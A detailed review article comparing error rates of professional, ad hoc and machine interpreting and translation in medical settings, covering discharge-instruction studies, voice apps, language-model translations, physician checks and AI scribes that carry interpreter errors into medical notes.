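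Interpreters also left out much of the severity of patients' pain. Hmong has few adverbs like "severely" or "extremely", so speakers often convey the strength of pain through loudness, pitch and drawn-out words. Patients spoke pain words with emphasis 1,131 times, compared with 150 times for interpreters. Ta and colleagues do not expect interpreters to imitate a patient's voice. An interpreter could put the emphasis into words, for example by saying that the pain is severe, but those in the extracts mostly gave flat, factual reports. None of the doctors expressed empathy in response to the stories. The interpreting may be only partly responsible, because doctors also have little time, and the researchers had no visits without interpreters for comparison.

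The study has no severity scale. Only four interpreters covered the 27 visits, so the numbers may reflect a few people's habits. Its main contribution is describing a kind of loss that sentence-by-sentence scoring could easily grade as minor.

### Comparing the rates

The studies' headline percentages differ partly because they divide by different things. The per-visit figures below are calculated from the published results.

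| Study | Unit | Overall rate and denominator | Judged significant | Significant per visit | Who judged | Severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues, 2012 | Single error | 33 errors per visit | 18% of errors | About 6 | Research team | Yes or no |
| Nápoles and colleagues | Text unit | 30% of units | 7.1% of errors (moderate or high) | About 2 | Two internists | Four levels |
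| Pham and colleagues | Passage | 55% of passages | 77% of alterations | About 25 | Research team | Yes or no, then harmful or helpful |
| Jackson and colleagues | Utterance | 31% of utterances | 5% of utterances | About 5 to 9 | Two internists | Yes or no, then harmful or helpful |
| Parente and colleagues | Segment | 72% of segments | 38% of segments | About 20 | Research team | Harmful or helpful |
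| *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* | Single error | About 3 errors per interview | About 35% of errors | About 1 | Two physicians | Yes or no |
| Ta and colleagues | Smallest meaningful stretch of talk | 353 interpreted units for 729 spoken | Not graded | Not graded | Research team, mostly Hmong speakers | None |

The number of significant errors per visit ranges from about one to 25. An average would be meaningless because the raters did not agree on what to count. Raters in Tehran recorded about three errors in each 15-minute interview, while the American studies that counted errors found around 30 per visit. Untrained relatives in Tehran are unlikely to have been ten times as accurate. The text of the Tehran study describes about half the errors as important, but its counts are 22 of 61 for one rater and 23 of 66 for the other.

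The choice of unit affects these rates too, as it did for the 2003 recordings. Nápoles and colleagues recorded only the most serious error in each unit, so three errors in a long unit counted as one error.

Jackson and colleagues compared figures with different denominators when they described their 5% as an order of magnitude below the 53% for hospital interpreters in 2003. Their figure is a share of all utterances, including those interpreted correctly, while the 53% is a share of errors. As a share of alterations, their figure is about 16%, which is still much lower than 53%, but by a factor of about three.

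The conversations also differed. An interpreter has more chances to do harm when a family is deciding whether to continue life support than when a patient is collecting a repeat prescription. Language probably matters too. In Jackson's clinic, the share of utterances altered ranged from 22% in Spanish to 35% in Vietnamese, although individual interpreters' skill could account for some of that difference. A fair comparison between human and machine would require both to interpret the same conversations and the same raters to score the results.

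### Findings that recur

Trained interpreters often make errors. Professionals altered or mistranslated about a quarter of the units in the California clinic and more than half of the passages in intensive care. Most errors in routine visits were minor, but patients still commonly faced at least one that could have affected their care.

Professional interpreters did better than ad hoc interpreters in both of the later American comparisons, though on different measures. In the 2012 study, a smaller share of their errors had potential consequences, and in the California study they made far fewer errors. Neither study was randomized. Staff at the California clinic thought it would be unethical to assign untrained interpreters to patients at random, so such a trial may never be done.

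Omissions were usually the most common type of error, except in Tehran, where one rater counted 41 additions and 14 omissions. The researchers there suggest that relatives knew they had forgotten something and filled the gap, and relatives who lived with the patient added more. Some of the other types are harder to compare because of how studies defined them. Pham and colleagues used "editorialization" for any passage that combined at least two kinds of alteration, even if the interpreter expressed no opinion.

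Long stretches of speech also led to more errors in several studies. Parente and colleagues found that interpreters lost more information and more expressions of support when staff spoke more sentences before pausing. Sinow, Corso and colleagues (2017), in *Alterations in Spanish Language Interpretation During Pediatric Critical Care Family Meetings*, found the same pattern in nine meetings, where interpreters altered 56% of utterances. Kwan and colleagues describe two studies in which remote interpreters spoke almost simultaneously with the doctor or patient and made fewer errors than interpreters who waited for a pause, perhaps because they had less to remember. When interpreters wait for a pause, Sinow and colleagues advise doctors to say fewer than 20 words at a time and to ask the interpreter to interrupt them.

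## Blinded comparisons of translated discharge instructions

People and machines are easier to compare fairly on written translation than on live interpreting, because a professional and a machine can translate the same page and a grader can score both versions without knowing which is which. Discharge instructions suit this kind of test because they cover medicines, warning signs and follow-up appointments, where mistakes can harm patients.

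*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) used 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families in 2023 and 2024. They ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, and most came from templates. Professional translators and an automatic system each translated all 34 into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The researchers then divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words.

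For each language, two other professional translators graded the translations. The same person graded both versions of a section without knowing where either came from, so a strict grader would have been strict with both. Among other things, they scored the severity of errors on a five-point scale where 1 was the worst.

| Score | Expected effect | English original | Error in the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
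| 1 | Harms the patient | Check that the nasogastric (feeding) tube is in place before each feeding | "Test tube" |
| 2 | Impairs care | Expect changes in sensation after surgery | "Changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | Call the cardiologist if the child is limping | An unintelligible word for "limping" |
| 4 | Unclear | Call the doctor about lethargy | "Excessive sleeping" |
| 5 | None | Call the orthopaedic resident on call | "On call" is missing |

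Martos and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. The next table gives the share of sections, and of whole sets of instructions, with at least one such error.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
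| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

### The professionals' errors

The machine did far worse than the professionals in every language except Spanish, but the professionals also made errors. In Chinese, 20 of their 34 translations contained at least one error that a grader thought could affect care. A hospital that accepted only error-free translations would reject most of the professional Chinese translations as well as the machine's.

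The tie in Spanish also depends on counting errors by section. The machine and the professionals each had ten sections with a clinically impactful error, but the machine's were spread over eight sets of instructions and the professionals' over four. Since a family receives the whole set, twice as many families would have received a clinically impactful error from the machine. With only 34 sets, this difference could easily be due to chance.

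Martos and colleagues also compared average scores. They set a non-inferiority margin of 0.2 points on the five-point scale, the largest shortfall against the professionals they would accept. The machine passed only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lay below 0.2. In Spanish it passed on completeness and on severity, where it averaged 4.66 against the professionals' 4.69. It narrowly failed on meaning and clearly failed on fluency. In the other three languages it failed on every measure.

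Even with a margin of 0.2, an average can hide rare, serious errors. If one section in 20 scored 1 instead of 5 and the rest were unchanged, the average would fall by 0.2. For patient safety, the share of sections with serious errors is therefore more informative than the average score.

### Who judged the severity

In most of the interpreter studies that graded the significance of errors, physicians or a research team judged it. In Seattle, the translators judged it themselves and referred an error to two paediatricians only when they were unsure of its clinical impact.

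A translator can tell that a word is wrong, but may not know how much the mistake matters to a sick child. Translating "lethargy" as "excessive sleeping" scored 4, which did not count as clinically impactful. A paediatrician might worry more about it, because lethargy in a baby can mean being hard to wake, and young babies normally sleep most of the day. Translators could also overrate an error by treating an awkward phrase as dangerous when most parents would understand it. A translator who was confident but mistaken about an error's severity had no reason to consult a paediatrician.

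After a joint training exercise, each translator graded about half the sections alone, so we don't know how often two graders would have agreed. Martos and colleagues also acknowledge that the graders may have recognized the machine translations by their style. If so, their opinion of machine translation could have influenced their scores. Such bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 92% against 13%, but it could explain part of the smaller gaps.

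### Tests of language models

The Seattle study tested Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation system from Microsoft, rather than a language model. The hospital had first compared Azure with a language model on two sets of instructions per language, and the language staff preferred Azure. The hospital's informatics leaders also strongly preferred it, because they worried that a language model would hallucinate.

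Translations made without language models were still unsafe. The published examples of the most harmful errors are a missing instruction to take rescue medicines and the "test tube" mistake. Neither involves an invented instruction.

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, ran a similar blinded test with a language model. They selected 20 passages, averaging 75 words, from instructions written at a children's hospital in Boston. On 1 December 2024, they had ChatGPT-4o (20 November 2024 version) translate the passages into six languages. Some professional translators translated the passages themselves, and others corrected ChatGPT's drafts. The 42 graders included translators, clinicians and family caregivers.

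ChatGPT-4o roughly matched the professionals in Spanish and Bengali, scored somewhat lower in Arabic and Chinese, and did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professionals. A language model of that generation thus had much the same weakness as Seattle's translation system. Brewster and colleagues reported average ratings, so their results do not show how many passages contained a dangerous error.

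Other studies have counted potentially harmful translations. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency-department instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. At most 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

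Even when 90% of sentences are accurate, many instruction sets contain a mistake. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence set would have a 35% chance of being error-free. The 6% figure suggests that most of the mistakes Kong and colleagues found were harmless.

That figure is very hard to reconcile with Seattle's, where 88% of the machine's Chinese instructions had a clinically impactful error. The graders' standards probably explain much of the gap. Seattle's graders found clinically impactful errors in 59% of the professionals' Chinese instructions, about ten times the highest rate of potential harm that Kong and colleagues reported for a machine, and professional translators are unlikely to be ten times as dangerous as Google Translate. The type of system cannot explain the gap, because Google Translate also did well in Chinese in Kong's study. As with the interpreter studies, percentages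 from different teams cannot be ranked against each other.

The best scores for a language model come from *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026). The team refined a prompt on smaller batches, then had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 randomly chosen instructions from the second half of 2024. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters gave the translations an average of 5.0 for severity, the best possible score. One reviewer marked down a single translation for rendering "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, but on further review the team accepted it as one of several correct terms.

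The study found no unacceptable translations among 100, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. It also had no human translations for comparison. The professional translators in Seattle averaged only 4.69 for severity in Spanish, so either Claude did better or the Boston reviewers were more lenient. The same reviewers would have to grade both to determine which.

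*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. The researchers wrote four short sets of instructions based on real ones, and each tool translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional translator per language graded the translations without knowing which tool had produced them.

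Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful wording in two of the four Albanian translations and one of the four Portuguese ones. ChatGPT-4 produced none, but with only 12 translations per tool, its true rate of potentially harmful translations could still be around one in five.

The graders' comments also suggest that they were a little generous in giving ChatGPT-4 a clean record. In Albanian instructions about bleeding in pregnancy, it left the word "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate", so a reader might think the result was about her own heart. But it explained an unfamiliar medical acronym, which probably helped the reader. The graders criticized all three tools for translating a medicine's name in the chest-pain instructions, because patients need the English name at the pharmacy.

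All of these models are old as of late 2026. The newest with a stated version is ChatGPT-4o from November 2024, so the studies may understate what current models can do. They also cannot show whether newer models have closed the gap in Somali or Armenian.

### Differences between languages

Earlier studies had found large differences between languages. Khoong and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google Translate translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger et al., 2021) tested 20 common phrases in seven languages and found accuracy ranging from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. HealthDay's *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge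 Instructions* (2024) describes a study from that year in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

The usual explanation, that the machines had less text to learn from in some languages, fits the results for Somali, Armenian and Haitian Creole but not those for Chinese or Bengali. Chinese is one of the best-documented languages, yet the machines did worse than professionals in both Seattle and Boston. Martos and colleagues point out that Chinese grammar differs greatly from English, which makes translation harder. ChatGPT-4o matched the professionals in Bengali, which researchers usually class as underrepresented online, but the professionals' Bengali translations set a lower standard, averaging only 3.5 out of 5.

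Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in Russian to long, awkward sentences in the English originals. But the tools did better in Spanish and Chinese, so if they translated the same originals into those languages, the sentences can explain only part of the difference.

Extra training on a hospital's own documents may not help much. Seattle Children's gave its translation system 1,917 professionally translated documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. In a small blinded comparison, staff preferred the retrained system only in Vietnamese. The vendor did not offer retraining for Somali, the language that needed it most. A good result in Spanish is a poor predictor of results in other languages, so a hospital has to test each one separately.

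### Whether doctors notice harmful mistranslations

A doctor who uses a translation tool usually cannot read the output. One common check is back-translation, in which the tool translates its output back into English. Another is quality estimation, in which a separate model predicts how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested back-translations and quality labels on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real discharge instructions alongside Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw back-translations, while the other 30 saw a label such as "retains most of the meaning". Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether each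 translation was accurate and how dangerous it was.

The researchers scored the physicians on both accuracy and confidence. Each right decision added the physician's confidence (from 1 to 5) divided by 5, and each wrong decision subtracted it. Averaged over all the sentences and expressed as a percentage, the score could range from −100 to 100, with random guessing at about 0. Without help, one group averaged only 8 and the other 11. Quality labels raised the second group's score to 20, but back-translation made no significant difference to the first group's.

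For the more dangerous errors, back-translation worked much better. The table shows how many physicians made the right decision about some of the sentences.

| English sentence, shortened | Danger of the Chinese version | With back-translation | With a quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis, with three medicines to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
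| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Do not drink or drive while taking Norco, a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The model's labels were often wrong for the dangerous translations. Of the nine that posed a moderate or greater risk, the model labelled two as fully consistent with the original and five as retaining most of its meaning, so a physician who trusted the labels would have given those seven to patients.

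Back-translation did not improve the overall score because physicians who used it were worse at recognizing good translations. Translating the text back can introduce new errors, which make a sound translation look faulty. It can also hide a real error by correcting it. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on what happens after a physician rejects a translation. If a professional can translate the page that afternoon, the rejection does little harm, but otherwise the patient may go home with instructions in English.

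The researchers deliberately chose many error-prone sentences, so the results do not show how often doctors would miss a harmful error in ordinary use. Doctors in a busy emergency department might also check less carefully than volunteers in an experiment.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, tried to make back-translation easier to use. Their system writes questions about the English original, such as how often to take a medicine. It answers each question from both the original and the back-translation, and a mismatch suggests an error. On artificial errors, the answers matched much less often when a translation changed the meaning than when it contained a spelling mistake. The method also did better than other automatic measures in simulated decisions about whether to accept a translation. Ki and colleagues did not test it with physicians.

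Patients are unlikely to catch translation errors that their doctors miss. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., short Spanish messages with English translations and asked them to choose which of two pictures matched each message. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice any of the types of error, including clumsy English that other English speakers had noticed in earlier checks. There were only 63 such visitors and the stakes were low, but patients reading translated instructions are in a similar position to them. Even a nonsensical phrase such as "changes in poetry" may not prompt a parent to call the hospital.

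Awkward wording tends to reduce people's trust more than a wrong meaning does, although the wrong meaning can be more misleading, according to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025). Readers could therefore trust a fluent translation with the wrong dose more than a clumsy one with the right dose, and miss the error.

### The American rule on human review

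Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care. It covers health programmes that receive federal funds, among others, as the National Health Law Program (2024) explains. The requirement for human review of machine translation comes from 2024 regulations under this section, and it applies in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care
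- accuracy is essential
- the original is complex, non-literal or technical

Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) justified the requirement by citing studies that found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings", according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*.

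The translation requirement still stands, although a federal court struck down other parts of the 2024 regulations in October 2025. Those parts concern gender identity, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. Enforcement of language access may still weaken because of a separate rule under Title VI, an older civil rights law that also protects people with limited English. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that HHS will no longer treat a practice as discrimination under that law merely because it harms one group more than others. The wording of the translation requirement stays the same, but hospitals may feel less pressure to provide good translations.

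The Boston study offers some evidence that human review works. In most of the six languages, graders rated human-corrected ChatGPT-4o drafts at least as highly as translations that professionals had written from scratch. They preferred the corrected drafts 46.5% of the time and the professional translations 28.4%. Correcting a draft took seven minutes on average, compared with 17 for a new translation.

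The time savings were smallest in Armenian, where correcting took 11 minutes and translating took 13. In Somali, correcting took only four minutes instead of 21, even though the machine drafts were among the worst. The corrected Somali versions scored lower than the professional translations for completeness and fluency, so the reviewer may have accepted too much of the machine's wording, which a rule requiring review would not necessarily prevent.

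Some researchers think comparing machines only with professional translators overlooks what patients usually receive. Elaine Khoong, who worked on the 2019 study and on Kong's, notes in UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS* that patients often receive instructions only in English. In one study, 8% of patients who preferred another language received written discharge instructions in it. Khoong favours considering machine translation for low-risk messages from English to Spanish, when both doctor and patient know it could be wrong.

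Kokorelias and colleagues would also allow machine translation of routine discharge instructions if staff verify the translation and ask patients to explain the instructions in their own words. They would require a professional for consent discussions and complex diagnoses. That seems reasonable for Spanish. In Somali, the Seattle system made a potentially consequential error in nearly every section. An unchecked Somali translation could therefore be more dangerous than English instructions that a family knows it cannot read, though a carefully corrected one would be safer than either.

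## Tests of spoken interpreting by machine

Researchers have tested machine interpreting much less than written machine translation. When they tried apps in live visits, they mostly asked whether doctors and patients were satisfied, which is weak evidence of accuracy when neither understands the other's language. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, checked the translations for errors and had a clinician judge which ones mattered.

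### Google Translate against trained interpreters

Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of real outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and kept the doctors' "ums" and unfinished sentences. In early 2026, Google Translate's voice mode and human interpreters each translated all 14 into six languages, for 84 machine and 84 human translations. Professional translators who had not seen the originals translated these back into English, and two researchers compared the results with the originals. A clinician who did not know the language, or whether a person or the app had produced the translation, then decided whether the errors were clinically significant.

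The clinician found significant errors in 28 of the app's translations (33.3%) and four of the interpreters' (4.8%). The table shows how many of the 14 passages in each language had errors.

| Language | App, clinically significant | Interpreter, clinically significant | App, linguistically wrong | Interpreter, linguistically wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
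| Amharic | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 4 | 28 | 17 |

One of the significant errors turned "every morning even if you don't have a headache" into "if you don't have a headache every morning", which could confuse a patient about when to take a medicine. As with written translation, the app did much better in some languages than in others. It made significant errors in 14% of the Spanish and Vietnamese translations and 43% of those in other languages.

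The interpreters had completed a four-week course in 2024 or 2025, and none held national board certification. Each language apparently had only one interpreter, so each human score reflects one person's work. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four significant errors and did barely better than the app. Without Amharic, the total for significant errors would be 24 out of 70 for the app and one out of 70 for the interpreters.

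The Burmese and Swahili rows seem inconsistent. The clinician reviewed only passages that the researchers had marked as partly or totally wrong, yet found eight significant errors in Burmese, where the table lists four wrong passages. Most likely, the table's "linguistically wrong" columns count only the totally wrong passages. If so, the clinician considered at least six partly wrong translations significant, although the researchers had defined "partly wrong" as leaving the clinical meaning basically intact. The table would then not show what share of each side's errors were significant.

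### How fair the comparison was

The interpreters worked from the original recordings, while an investigator read the passages aloud to the app. This probably favoured the app, because one person reading clearly is easier for a speech recognition model than a clinic recording. But a reader may not reproduce the pauses and stress that help a listener follow a rambling sentence.

The passages were also about four times as long as the 20-word maximum that Sinow and colleagues recommend to doctors. In a real visit, an interpreter could interrupt, and a doctor might give the app one sentence at a time.

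The test included only English speech from doctors, so the results don't show how well the app would interpret a patient describing chest pain in Amharic. An error there could lead the doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

The grading also had weaknesses. Back-translation can introduce or hide errors. One researcher graded all the app's translations and the other graded all the interpreters', so a difference in strictness could look like a difference in accuracy. Both had first graded a sample of 20, with a reported kappa of 0.85 and four disagreements. But four disagreements in 20 would mean 80% raw agreement, and an ordinary kappa can't be higher than raw agreement. Both figures can be right only if the researchers calculated kappa another way, such as by giving partial credit for near misses.

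The blinded clinician provided some protection against uneven grading, because they could dismiss harmless errors if the researcher grading the app was too strict. But if the researcher grading the interpreter was too lenient, serious errors may never have reached the clinician. The true gap could therefore be somewhat smaller than the reported one, though it would take a lot of leniency to explain 28 against four. Only one clinician judged significance, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

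The paper also contains two sets of test statistics. For linguistic errors, the abstract gives a chi-squared value of 19.78 and the results section gives 7.12. For clinical errors, the values are 45.07 and 24.00. Feinberg and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs in which one side was wrong and the other right:

chi-squared = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of passages that only the app got wrong, and c is the number that only the interpreter got wrong. The totals for linguistic errors differ by 11 (28 minus 17), so b − c is 11 and chi-squared cannot exceed 11. For clinical errors it cannot exceed 24, so both chi-squared values in the abstract are impossible. The same values appear in the abstract of the March preprint, *There’s not an APP for That* (2026), and apparently nobody updated them.

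The values in the results section do fit the table. For linguistic errors, b = 14 and c = 3 give 7.12. The clinical value of 24.00 is possible only if c is zero, so the app also made a clinically significant error every time an interpreter did. Those passages may have been especially hard, or the back-translators may have introduced the same mistake into both versions. The app's disadvantage is still statistically significant with the corrected values, but the test treats the 84 pairs as independent when they are the same 14 passages used six times.

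### LingualAI in scripted visits

*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built for clinics, which came closer to human performance. The University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston developed LingualAI, and its own staff evaluated it. The system is a cascade with an added step that refines the transcript using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary.

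Native speakers of English and Spanish acted out three scripted ear, nose and throat visits with 33 lines in total. LingualAI and certified medical interpreters each translated every line, in both directions. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the recordings on 12 scales from 1 to 5, without being told which were which.

Singh and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 points. LingualAI passed on three scales, scoring 0.07 points below the interpreters on terminology, 0.13 below on meaning and 0.14 below on completeness. It failed on the other nine. It was close on grammar and vocabulary, but 0.50 points behind on clarity and 1.13 behind on fluency. With the 0.20 margin used in the Seattle study of discharge instructions, it passed only on terminology.

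According to Singh and colleagues, most of LingualAI's remaining errors were in delivery, such as a mechanical rhythm or a misplaced pause. But poor clarity can be a safety problem, because patients can't follow a correct instruction if they can't make it out. LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds to translate each message. That would add almost ten minutes to a visit with 60 remarks, though Singh and colleagues consider it a normal conversational pause. LingualAI cost three or four cents for a ten-minute conversation, compared with about $7 to $11 for an interpreter by telephone or video.

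The clinicians did not agree closely. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle many raters and missing ratings, was 0.31. They had not been trained together, and Singh and colleagues think some were stricter than others. The median score was also 5 on every scale, so there was little variation for them to agree about. The clinicians may also have recognized the synthetic voice, but Singh and colleagues point out that this would probably have counted against LingualAI, so it doesn't undermine the three passes.

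A more basic limitation is that the clinicians rated quality on 12 scales, none of which covered what an error could do to the patient. The closest was clinical confidence, on which LingualAI averaged 4.22 and the interpreters 4.82. As in the Seattle study, an average could also hide a rare, serious error such as a badly mistranslated dose, though Singh and colleagues don't report any error like that. The three passes show that LingualAI was usually accurate in these scripts, but finding out how often it makes a dangerous mistake would require a much larger test.

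The scripts may also have made the task easier. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese as the speaker talked. On a prepared speech by former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, the best system conveyed the meaning about as well as the better human interpreters. On an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, no system did nearly as well as they did.

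Neither recording was medical, but patients talk more like someone in an interview than someone reading a speech. Feinberg's passages came from unscripted speech, and even in Spanish the app made a significant error in two of 14 passages. Unscripted speech may partly explain why the app looked worse than LingualAI, although the two studies also used different systems and scoring methods.

People and machines also made different kinds of errors in Ding's test. The human interpreters tended to leave things out selectively while keeping the speaker's general line of thought. Even the best systems were more likely to distort the meaning or lose track of the conversation.

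Ding also describes a study by Ioannidis of speeches translated between English and Greek, in which the interpreter made 49 errors and an AI system made 28. Most of the interpreter's errors were omissions. The rates of major errors were closer, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the AI system. The AI system worked from a written transcript, which made its task easier.

### Clinic conversations from Chinese into Japanese

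*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 20 real heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) and Google Translate received typed transcripts. Only UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app, received speech, which came from a research assistant reading the transcripts aloud. ChatGPT was also told who was speaking and what kind of clinic it was.

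Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 exchanges on a scale of 0 to 5. ChatGPT's median score was 5, and the other two tools each had a median of 2. An investigator had chosen the 40 from 2,450 exchanges, excluding any that all three tools had translated identically, so the scores can't show how often a tool would go wrong in a whole visit. No human interpreted the conversations, so the scores also can't show whether ChatGPT was as good as a professional. Japanese speakers without interpreter training also rated their satisfaction. The paper's text gives ChatGPT the highest satisfaction score, but the results table gives that score to UD Talk, apparently because someone mixed up the columns.

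UD Talk relies mainly on Google's translation technology, and 87% of its translations were identical to Google Translate's. When someone read clearly from a transcript, speech recognition therefore changed at most about 13% of the output, so most of the weak scores must have come from the translation step.

In one example, a relative said that the patient's "kidney index" was very bad and that he really couldn't have any more injections. Google Translate and UD Talk produced a phrase about the index finger of his kidney. ChatGPT's Japanese reads far better and correctly refers to his kidney function, and Chao and colleagues present it as the right translation. But in it the relative also says that someone had told them the patient must not have injections, which is not in the original. A doctor might conclude that a colleague had already ruled injections out. This error is an addition, and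 also a hallucination by the definition used for other model output.

None of these studies included an ad hoc interpreter. Feinberg and colleagues chose Google Translate because free clinics that serve refugees and immigrants often use it. In these clinics, the alternative may be a relative or no interpreter. An app that makes a significant error in a third of passages is clearly worse than a trained interpreter, but it is not known whether it is worse than a patient's relative.

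### How interpreting errors reach the medical note

An interpreting error can persist after the visit if it gets into the medical record. Rabotin (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested how often this happens when an AI scribe writes the note. The team scripted five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors, modelled on those in the studies by Flores, Pham, Jackson, Parente and their colleagues. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, recorded the parts of the patient, the clinician and the interpreter. In August 2025, the team played the recordings to two commercial scribes, one with explicit support for Spanish (vendor A) and one that used GPT-4o (vendor B).

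The first scribe carried 55% of the errors into its notes and the second carried 60%.

| Interpreter's errors | Number in the scripts | In vendor A's notes | In vendor B's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| Omissions | 9 | 6 (67%) | 7 (78%) |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 (57%) | 4 (57%) |
| Additions | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |
| In interpreting the patient or caregiver | 10 | 8 (80%) | 10 (100%) |
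| In interpreting the clinician | 10 | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) |

The largest difference is between speakers. When a patient said his throat itched and the interpreter said it was burning, both notes recorded a burning throat. The recording included the patient's words, but the scribes usually followed the English version. But when the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, vendor A's note still mentioned it, so that scribe must have used some of the Spanish.

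When the clinician spoke, the scribes could use the original English and ignore the interpreter. That explains the lower rates, but it doesn't make the patient safer. In one script, the doctor said to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four, the same mistake that Nápoles and colleagues had recorded in California. Both notes gave six hours. Rabotin counted this as an error that did not propagate, which is correct for the note. But the patient would go home believing the tablets should be taken every four hours, and any doctor who checked the record would think the patient had been told six. A scribe that detected the mismatch could alert the doctor while the patient was still in the room.

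The omission rates are hard to interpret because scribes also leave things out on their own. One doctor told a patient not to use a steroid cream for more than ten days, and the interpreter dropped the limit. Vendor B's note included the limit, but vendor A's did not. Vendor A's scribe may have relied on the interpreter's version, or it may have picked up the limit in English and left it out of its summary. Running the same scripts with correct interpreting would help separate these explanations, but the published results don't include that comparison.

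In the most worrying case, the doctor asked, "Have you noticed any black stools or bright-red blood in the stool?" The interpreter asked only about bright red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had also denied black stools. Black stools can indicate bleeding in the stomach or upper intestine, so a doctor who relied on the note might rule out such bleeding.

The interpreter's omission here led to an addition in the note. The addition is propagation because it came from an earlier error, and a hallucination because the patient never gave that answer. A scoring system that allows only one label per error would miss one of these. Leaving the answer out of the note would have been less dangerous, since the next doctor could have seen that the question was still open.

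Rabotin counted these unsupported denials as propagation but also reported the results without them. In the other case, vendor A's note included "no other hearing problems" after the interpreter had left out the patient's remark about not hearing well. Without both cases, the rates fall to 45% for vendor A and 55% for vendor B.

With only 20 errors, the true rates could range from about a third to three-quarters or more. The differences between types of error are even less certain, since there were only four additions. The team also chose the errors, so the study shows what can happen to an interpreter's mistake but not how often notes from real visits contain one.

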